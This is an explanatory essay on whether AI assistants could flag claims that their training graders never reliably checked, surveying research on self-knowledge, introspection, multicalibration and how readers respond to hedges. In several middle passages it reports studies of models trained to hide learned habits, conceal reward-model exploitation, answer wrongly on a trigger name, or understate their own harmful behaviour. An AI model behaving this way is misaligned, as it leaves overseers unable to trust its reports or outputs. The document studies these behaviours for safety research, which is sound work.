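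For some claims, users would wait forever for better grading. More pharmacists can improve the grading of drug claims, but no expert can supply an answer key for the main cause of Prohibition's failure. Reporting weak grading on that question gives the developer little to fix, so only the user can act on the information, by treating the explanation as one view among several. The case for telling only the developer is therefore strongest where grading can be improved and waiting for the improvement does little harm.

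A developer could send itself the full report and show users only the one line that matters to them. Studies would have to test whether users act more sensibly on that line than on a general notice. The model could also learn to confess less if users gave more thumbs-down ratings to answers with admissions and the developer trained on those ratings, because candour would again lower its reward. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep such ratings out of training.

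## Can a model know which of its claims were checked?

An assistant can flag a claim truthfully only if it has information about how graders treated claims of that type. It might infer this from text about how developers train models. Its training might have left a trace it can report. Or the developer, which chose the graders, might supply the information.

### What a model can infer from its reading

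Pretraining text includes a lot about how developers make assistants. A model can infer from it that programs test code, that people pick the better of two answers, and that nobody has an answer key for why Prohibition failed. If asked which sentence of the answer about alcohol was hardest to grade, the model could pick the one about why Prohibition failed without any information about its own training.

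Two models pretrained on the same text would give the same answer about which of their claims were checked, whatever their graders did. Suppose one developer hired pharmacists to grade answers about drugs and another used raters with no medical training. If both models state that experts usually check medical answers, the one graded by untrained raters is wrong, and nothing in its pretraining text would correct it.

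Much of what models say about themselves does seem to be general knowledge of this kind. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioural tests on 12 model versions from six labs. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. Each model then predicted its own rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. Predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with the measured rates, at 0.16 and 0.28. Models also understated their own harmful behaviour, predicting rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model with the same bias might overstate how carefully anyone had checked its claims.

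A developer can also train a model to describe itself in a certain way. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that when a model has been trained to deny being conscious, its later denials are not evidence. Likewise, if a developer trained its assistant to say that pharmacists had reviewed its drug answers, that statement would be as reliable as the developer.

### Reporting a trained habit

In early work on self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models estimate, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as mixed but generally positive on whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model trained to predict it. Those models were at the level of GPT-3, and the ability they showed is closer to calibration than to knowing which claims were checked.

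Betley and colleagues came closer to the question in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to take risky gambles or write insecure code. None of the examples described the habit, yet the models could describe it afterwards. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) quotes one such description: "The code I write is insecure."

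In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these set-ups while changing only a tiny part of one layer of each model. All the answers about risk reported the trained habit, as did 85% of those about insecure code. In a game where the model had to get a person to say a secret word, 66% of answers reported the habit for one word and 56% for another. Adding one fixed pattern to an untrained model's activations worked about as well as the training.

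That simplicity suggests that a pattern that pushes a model towards risky choices may also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks which it prefers, without any separate record of what training did. The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in the other's setting produced self-reports only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore found a separate trace for each habit, and no general record of training that a model could use to answer questions about drug claims.

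Binder and colleagues tested whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behaviour. They trained models on 30,000 examples to predict features of their own hypothetical answers, such as the second letter of a reply, and trained other models on the same facts. On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that the explanations several open models were trained to give also matched their changed behaviour better than their original behaviour.

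Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on longer outputs such as film reviews. It also disappeared for sycophancy, the habit here most closely linked to weak grading. Llama predicted whether it would switch answers under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by working out its answer internally and then checking that answer for the property in question. If so, a model can't use this method to find out how its answers were graded, because what it would write today doesn't show how someone scored similar answers during training.

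Later results on self-prediction are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no privileged access.

Models can also follow rules they cannot list. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Training raised the share of dishes in which it avoided all five from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and 0.16 or 0.07 afterwards, depending on the training method. Adding 20 examples in which the model described its own rules didn't help. Yet when asked what it would personally put in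 a dish, it gave answers that matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from each ingredient's usual rate. The model could predict its behaviour case by case but could not state the rule, and a provenance flag requires something more like the rule.

#### A score doesn't show whether the grader was right

Even if a model could describe its trained habits perfectly, it couldn't reliably flag which of its claims had been checked, because a training score doesn't show who gave it or whether that person was judging truth or clarity. If a rater approved a false drug warning, the model could detect the error only if it had already learned the correct information in pretraining. That is least likely for the obscure drugs that untrained raters find hardest to judge.

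A model might still learn something about its graders from a long series of scores, for instance that they like confident answers. In the closest experiment, *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of models known habits and trained a small add-on, the adapter, that gets a model to describe its own habit. They tested the adapter on a benchmark of 56 other models, all trained to hide what they had learned, and 50 gave a correct description at least some of the time.

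One of their test cases was a model that had learned to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal this. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of its 52 known behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores. The model could therefore report some of what it had learned to do to score well with a flawed reward model, but nothing in its reports identified the reward model as flawed.

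Another test supports this conclusion. The researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter got most of the models to report at least once that they complied with such requests, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to produce. A grader's qualifications would not normally appear in the training text at all.

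The adapter also did worse at describing older habits, which the model already had when the adapter was trained. It described two planted habits 22% and 26% of the time when researchers added them after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% when they were there beforehand. Weak grading would be among the older influences on a commercial assistant, since it is present in much of the assistant's training.

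### Noticing an internal state

Another line of research tests whether models can report what is happening inside them as they run. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". The two models almost never reported an injection that hadn't happened, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

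Researchers have since reproduced the detection result in open models and questioned what it means. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had matched Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations. They conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is odd.

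Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a simple probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model scored 89.6%. The probe also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights, at 37.2%. The disturbance is so easy to detect that a model's success in locating it is weak evidence that the model can inspect the rest of its processing. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a related gap, in which open models registered an injection internally but denied it in their written answers.

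Weak grading might leave a trace that a probe could detect but the model could not report. None of these experiments looked for such a trace. They all tested disturbances to the model's activations while it was running, whereas grading ended before the conversation began.

### Why a familiar claim may be an unchecked one

Models have an internal signal that resembles knowing whether they know something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many simpler components, and found some components that were active almost only for known entities and others that were active almost only for unknown ones.

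When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity component in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 test questions. Strengthening the known-entity component led it to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, components associated with being unable to answer are active by default. If the model recognises the subject, known-entity components suppress them and the model answers. It therefore replied "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise.

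The mechanism fails when the model is familiar with a name but not with the answer to the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. For a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. The known-entity components were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the Anthropic team suppressed them, the model also declined to name a paper by him.

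A common myth would pass this test. Many people believe that Prohibition made it a crime to drink alcohol, but the constitutional amendment banned making, selling and transporting it. Prohibition appears in thousands of a model's training documents, so the known-entity signal would not stop the model from repeating the myth, and graders may never have scored an answer on the point. Conversely, a sum can be new to the model even though programs have reliably checked sums of that type.

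A more basic problem is that the signal exists before any grader has scored an answer, so it can't record which answers graders checked. Ferrando and colleagues found their components in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant. The same components then controlled when the assistant declined to answer, so later training had apparently made use of a signal that pretraining created.

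### What the developer can supply

The developer doesn't have to rely on the model's self-knowledge, because it can look at its own files. Some tools already connect a model's output to its training text. The best known is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

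1. Software finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, so that common phrases don't clutter the screen.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

Searching one OLMo model's 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, takes about four and a half seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user can open a training document containing those words and often follow a link to the original web page.

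This can help with fact-checking, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output or as support for it. A false claim such as the Prohibition myth would have many matches if a thousand pages repeated it.

OLMoTrace searches the data from later training, where the grading takes place. In one example, a line of working in a combinatorics answer matched a document from that stage. But a match doesn't show who graded the text, what they were judging or whether they were right. Some of this data consists of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so the matching text might come from a rejected answer. And when a model learns from scores on its own attempts, those attempts aren't in any dataset unless the developer saves them.

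Word-for-word matching has further limits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it breaks down on longer pieces of code when the variables have been renamed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) studied moral judgements by an OLMo model and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision, the part a reader would most want to trace.

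Methods that trace a claim to its source without depending on exact wording are improving. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained models on invented encyclopedia articles and then tried to find the article that supported each answer. Their best method put the right article in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the strongest ordinary search. The method looks for the source of a claim but doesn't look for the grade the claim received.

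Tracing a behaviour to particular graded answers is harder. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another by giving bonus rewards to some of its early answers, then tested whether standard methods could pick out the rewarded answers. The methods did more than four times as well as chance, but so did a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by how much they would change the model. Results for individual answers also changed from one training run to the next. There was a real cause to find, because in a closely related set-up, removing the rewarded answers had weakened the behaviour and removing random ones had not.

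Provenance flags don't require this kind of tracing, because they concern types of claim. A developer with a verification record could put it in the assistant's instructions or use it in training. The assistant then wouldn't need to remember its own past, but it would have to decide which entry in the record applies to the sentence it is writing.

### Which type does a claim belong to?

The warning in the answer about alcohol reads: "Drinking alcohol while taking diazepam, a sedative, can slow breathing dangerously." So far it has counted as a drug-interaction claim, but a developer's record might have several entries that fit. The figures here are invented:

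| Possible claim type | What graders did | False claims they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | Raters with no medical training judged plausibility | 40% |
| Contents of official drug labels | A program compared the claim with the label | 2% |
| Safety warnings | A model checked that the answer included a warning | 90% |
| Biological causes and effects | Raters scored clarity only | Not measured |

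The assistant would flag the sentence unless it counted as a claim about a drug label. The developer therefore needs a rule for claims that fit more than one category, and each obvious rule has a drawback.

Using the worst record that applies is cautious, but so many sentences imply a cause or an effect that this rule would flag most of what an assistant writes and bring back the blanket disclaimer.

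Using the best record would remove the flag from the diazepam warning because the official label covers it. But the assistant can't know that the label covers the warning until it knows what the label says. Finding that out amounts to checking the claim, and the assistant could then cite the label.

The narrowest type of claim is the most informative, but it has the fewest graded examples. Suppose the record has an entry for claims about combining alcohol with diazepam and similar sedatives, and graders judged all 12 correctly. If their true error rate were 22%, they would still get all 12 right about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on so few claims can't establish that the graders were reliable.

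The sentence also contains more than one claim. It is easy to look up whether diazepam is a sedative. A pharmacist would need to judge whether the combination slows breathing, and whether that effect is dangerous depends partly on the dose. An assistant could split the sentence and flag only the parts that need it, but the reader would then have to follow several marks in one line.

Rewording a claim can change its type without changing much of its message. "The label for diazepam warns against drinking alcohol" is a claim about a document, which a program can check. "Don't drink while you are taking diazepam" is advice. A reader would probably act the same way on all three versions, yet the record might flag only two.

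Even when the types are clear, a small rate of sorting errors can make many of an assistant's flags wrong. If 100 of 1,000 claims belong to weakly graded types, an assistant that sorts claims correctly 95% of the time would flag 95 of those 100, but also 45 of the other 900. About a third of its 140 flags would be wrong.

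## Does training history predict errors that stated confidence misses?

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and gives each a 90% probability of being true. Of these, 700 are of types that graders reliably checked in training, and 300 are of types that graders did not reliably check.

| Claim types | Claims | Stated probability | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably checked | 700 | 90% | 672 | 96% |
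| Not reliably checked | 300 | 90% | 228 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated on average, but 72 of its 100 errors are among the 300 unchecked claims. A reader who sees only "90%" cannot tell which claims were unchecked.

If a mistake is eight times as bad as the effort of looking a claim up, trusting a claim stated with 90% confidence has an expected loss of 0.8 lookups. That is less than the one lookup needed to check it, so the reader trusts all 1,000 claims, and the 100 errors are as bad as 800 lookups. With flags, the expected loss from trusting a claim is 0.32 lookups if it is unflagged and 1.92 if it is flagged, so the reader looks up the 300 flagged claims and trusts the rest. The 28 remaining errors are as bad as 224 lookups, which brings the total loss to 524, about a third less than without flags.

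A developer that knew these error rates could get the same saving without flags by having the assistant state 96% confidence in the checked claims and 76% in the others.

### Calibration within groups

The flag tells the reader nothing about truth if the assistant has calibration within groups. With $c$ for stated confidence and $y$ equal to 1 for a true claim, as before, and $g$ for the group a claim belongs to, the condition is that for every probability $p$ and every group $g$,

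$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ g) = p$$

The condition fails in the example because, at $p = 0.9$, the left side is 0.96 for checked claims and 0.76 for unchecked ones. If the condition held, learning whether a claim was checked would not change its 90% chance of being true.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed a general form of this condition, multicalibration, to deal with unfair predictions. If a lender predicted that everyone in a poor community had the community's average chance of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would refuse loans to members who could repay them. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group from a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, but each must be fairly large, and a computer must be able to identify its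 members from the available data.

An algorithm can reach this condition by repeatedly correcting the predictions:

1. It looks for a group and a stated probability where the outcomes differ noticeably from the prediction.
2. It moves those predictions to the rate it observed.
3. It repeats this until no large gaps remain.

For the 1,000 claims, the algorithm would raise the stated confidence from 90% to 96% for the checked claims and lower it to 76% for the others. The Brier score would fall from 0.09 to about 0.082. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that such corrections need not make a predictor less accurate.

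Groups can overlap, so the method also avoids a problem that flags have with sorting claims. The warning about diazepam can count as both a drug-interaction claim and a safety warning, and the developer can ask for calibration in both groups without choosing between them.

However, the algorithm learns from claims that someone has marked true or false. An improved confidence percentage can therefore replace the flag on drug claims, which pharmacists could mark, but not on historical explanations, which have no established answers to check against.

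*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the method to language models, using groups of similar prompts. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found a real case much like the 1,000 claims. They built a predictor of whether the small open model Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, and calibrated it within topics. Among computer-security answers that the predictor rated 70% to 80% likely to be right, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right.

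The average combined two groups with very different accuracy. When the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, 50.0% of its final answers were right, at an average confidence of 75.6%. Of the other 53 answers, 90.6% were right, at an average confidence of 76.4%. These samples are small, but across four benchmarks, adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% compared with calibrating by topic alone. Separating the checked and unchecked claims in the invented example would lower the score by 9.3%.

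Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by how the model had reasoned, so their result doesn't show that training history would split them the same way. It also suggests that a developer might predict errors better from signs of doubt in the reasoning, which vary from one claim to the next, than from provenance flags, which treat every claim of a type alike. But the predictor needs labelled examples from the field where people will use it, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that one fitted to trivia may do badly on politics.

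### Confidence in claims that have no answer

Political opinions are an extreme case of claims that graders can't check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods for getting truthful judgements out of a model would assign less confidence to such claims than to claims with a definite answer.

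The researchers mixed right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims, such as that the law should treat bearing arms as part of personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to help ensure that nobody could objectively mark the political claims right or wrong. They tested Llama 3.1 70B with no training beyond pretraining, and it judged each claim without reasoning first.

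Some of the methods involved asking the model whether a claim was true and comparing the probabilities of a positive and a negative reply. Others used probes on its activations. The methods were not given answers for the mathematics or politics they were used on, though some probes were trained on labelled comparisons of which number was larger. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between.

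Canavan and colleagues measured this with relative confidence. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics and $X$ for an equal mixture of the mathematical and political scores, then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

Relative confidence is close to 100% when the political scores cluster tightly around the average mathematical score, and 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. All the methods designed to work without answers scored below 60%, even though some ranked mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two sets have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones.

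One method had the model label some examples and then used those labels to prompt it in the next round. According to a summary by the same researchers, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the model ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe did much better when the researchers trained it on the right answers for mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. The model's activations therefore held enough information to separate the two kinds of claim, but someone had to label which claims had no answer. A verification record could supply that kind of information.

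Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic. The two kinds of text differ so much that some methods merely learned to tell them apart, which also lowers relative confidence. The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the model. Graders had not shaped this model's answers, so the experiment can't show how weak grading affects an assistant's stated percentages. It matters to the flag debate because it shows that a method can rank answers well on a checkable subject and still give confident scores where there is no right answer.

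### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

In an older experiment, answers with the same stated confidence were much less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, a small early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on five other sets of questions. When its confidence was 60%, about 80% of its answers to familiar kinds of question were right, compared with 45% of its answers to the other sets. In an equal mix of the two, 62.5% of the answers would be right, so the 60% confidence would look well calibrated.

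Kamath and colleagues also trained a second program to predict which answers were right. It used the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage, and it learned partly from a different set of unfamiliar questions. With a target of 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of questions, up from 48% when it relied on the model's confidence alone. With a perfect predictor, it could have answered 75%.

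Leaving out passage length reduced coverage from 56% to 52%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also indicates which dataset a question came from. So a rough clue about a question's origin may have helped catch errors that confidence missed, as supporters of provenance flags hope. Leaving out the model's probabilities reduced coverage much further, to 25%, so the clue could not replace confidence. Strict marking caused some of the apparent overconfidence. In one sample of confident answers marked wrong, 62% were acceptable.

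Newer models have the same weakness on unfamiliar questions, and training only partly corrects it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports expected calibration errors of 34.4 percentage points on questions like those in the training set and 46.9 on other kinds. Fine-tuning for calibration cut these to 14.2 and 25.5. But on the other kinds of question, AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so stated confidence became more accurate on average but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

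Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found a similar split in biology. They gave models the results of published experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. When they trained a classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Half the hypotheses in every area were true by design, which probably helped calibration carry over. An assistant answering real questions can't count on the same share of true claims in every subject.

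Without extra training, the frontier models in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, made the opposite mistake from BERT and gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low. Readers who lowered these probabilities because of a flag would have made them less accurate.

Other results are more encouraging for a developer that can train confidence only on checkable claims. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a companion model that learned to estimate confidence from mathematical reasoning. Its estimates carried over to factual questions, where its lead over other methods grew. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved confidence on unfamiliar subjects even when it did little for accuracy. However, training on medical cases did not help with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, even though training on HotpotQA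 improved results on medical cases.

Developers therefore can't assume that calibration will carry over from one type of claim to another. They can test this where both types have answer keys, but historical explanations don't have one, so there they would have to extrapolate.

### Does grading one type of claim improve the others?

Training history could also predict errors through its effect on the accuracy of claims. As noted earlier, flags are informative only if good grading improves the accuracy of claims of the same type much more than that of other claims.

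In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well reward models judge answers when the test questions differ from the training questions, across 69 such changes. The reward models were built on LLaMA-30B, which is now long out of date. Some results looked excellent. One reward model, trained to judge answers about Python programming, picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time.

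More targeted tests gave much worse results. After training on general instructions and exam questions, a reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Reward models also favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Across all the tests, they chose the response that was more predictable to the untrained model 70% of the time and the correct response only 66% of the time.

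In commercial training, the grader is often a reward model. This older result suggests that a grader can do well on the examples its developer checked and still reward popular myths elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often that happens now. Clymer and colleagues also caution that results for reward models may not apply to models that write answers.

#### From easy questions to hard ones

Work on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model learns from easy questions and then answers harder ones, gives more reason for optimism. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy examples, from hard examples, and from none:

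$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

For example, if accuracy is 60% with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy examples recovered between 70% and 100%, mainly with Llama 2 models. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones contained more labelling mistakes. An assistant trained on simpler claims that graders can judge well might therefore become accurate on claims that they can't.

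Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found something similar inside models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Their best probe was trained only on easy questions in truthful contexts. On hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, it recovered 75% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported more mixed results. Reinforcement learning on easy tasks worked better than on hard tasks alone, but fine-tuned models lost accuracy when moving between easy and hard questions in either direction.

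Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that earlier studies were too optimistic. They used the results of thousands of models to sort questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. The gains mostly reached nearby levels, and training on a distant level sometimes left a model worse than before. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), however, found that with most training methods, models generalized from easy to hard versions of a problem. Models had more trouble applying a procedure to a problem presented in a different form.

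Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "hard". Hase and colleagues mostly used measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models and found that it was only weakly related to difficulty for people. For provenance flags, difficulty for people matters more because it affects whether a human grader can check a claim, and some claims that graders can't judge may be easy for the model.

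All these studies used questions with definite answers, though. College physics is a harder version of school physics, but asking for the main cause of Prohibition's failure is a different kind of question from asking when Prohibition began.

#### Programs that check and models that judge

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to comparing checked and unchecked types. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy worked on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended chat prompts, and a reward model scored its replies without an answer key.

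| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 7.7% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 14.3% | 64.2% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 79.4% |

On MATH500, the model trained on chat did almost as well as the model trained on mathematics that a program had checked. Training on the checked mathematics also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, though the training problems contained almost no programming. These results weaken the case for flags, because how graders treated a type of claim only weakly predicted how much the model improved at it.

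For open-ended requests, the type of training mattered much more. But the Arena-Hard percentages measure how often another model preferred the answers to those of an older GPT-4, not how many of their claims were true. So the experiment doesn't show whether scoring chat answers with a reward model made their factual claims more accurate or only more appealing. There was also so little training that it may mainly have brought out abilities the base model already had.

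Reliable grading can make overconfidence worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. On competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so the training did not reward lower confidence in answers that might be wrong. A provenance flag would not warn readers about such errors, because mathematical claims are among the most reliably checked.

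None of these studies grouped an assistant's claims by how its own graders had treated them and then compared the groups' accuracy at the same stated confidence. That comparison would answer the question directly, but it would need a way to measure errors on claims that nobody could check in training.

### A probability and the evidence behind it

A separate argument for flags applies even if every stated probability is right. Two claims can have the same probability while one estimate rests on far more evidence than the other. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of an argument. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. A coin that nobody has tossed and a coin that has come up heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses may both get a 50% chance of heads next time, but the second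 estimate rests on much more evidence.

Igoe and colleagues use "weight of evidence" differently, to mean how far a result shifts a belief. They measure it in decibans, and a shift of +10 multiplies the odds by ten. If one experiment shifts a belief by +10, from 50% to 91%, and another shifts it by −10, the belief returns to 50%. But the argument now has more weight in Keynes's sense, because there are two relevant experiments.

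The amount of evidence behind a stated confidence matters most when a reader learns something new. Suppose an assistant states 80% for both dates and drug interactions. The figure for dates comes from 1,000 checked claims, of which 800 were true, and the figure for drug interactions comes from 10, of which 8 were true. The reader then finds three false claims of each type. Adding them to the earlier counts lowers the estimate for dates to 79.8% (800 out of 1,003) and the estimate for drug interactions to 61.5% (8 out of 13).

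Both 80% figures lead to the same choice if the reader is only deciding whether to look up one claim now and the lookup will certainly settle the question. The number of checked claims helps when the reader must decide how far to trust the assistant after a mistake, or how much weight to give a conflicting opinion.

Two reporting standards separate how probable a claim is from how strong the evidence for it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted guidance in 2010 with separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as 55–80%. It bars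 analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

These standards are a better precedent for describing an assistant's evidence in general than for provenance flags. A confidence rating covers all the evidence for a judgement, including sources such as a drug's official label, while a provenance flag covers only how graders treated similar claims in training.

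Stated confidence and training history overlap more for claims that nobody can check. The IPCC guidance lets authors give a confidence level without a probability when the evidence doesn't support a number. An assistant following this guidance might drop the 80% from its explanation of why Prohibition failed, since nobody can test that figure, and say instead that historians disagree and that no grader checked explanations of this kind.

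## What readers do with flags, and with claims left unflagged

If someone preparing the school talk reads that no grader checked explanations like the one about Prohibition, they could look for a second opinion, cut the sentence, or ignore the flag. Even if flagged claims are wrong more often, the flag helps only readers who respond to it sensibly.

Studies of how people respond to warnings measure three outcomes: trust (how much people believe a system or want to use it again), checking (whether they open a source or search elsewhere), and accuracy (how often their final decision is right). Each can change without the others, since a reader can trust an answer less and still use it, or search the web and come away with a new mistake.

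The closest experiments tested hedges, confidence scores, source links and warning labels, not provenance flags. Their results apply only to the extent that readers would respond to provenance flags in the same way.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured all three outcomes. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers with source links, taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw the answers without added hedges. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half had an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

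| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
| Reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

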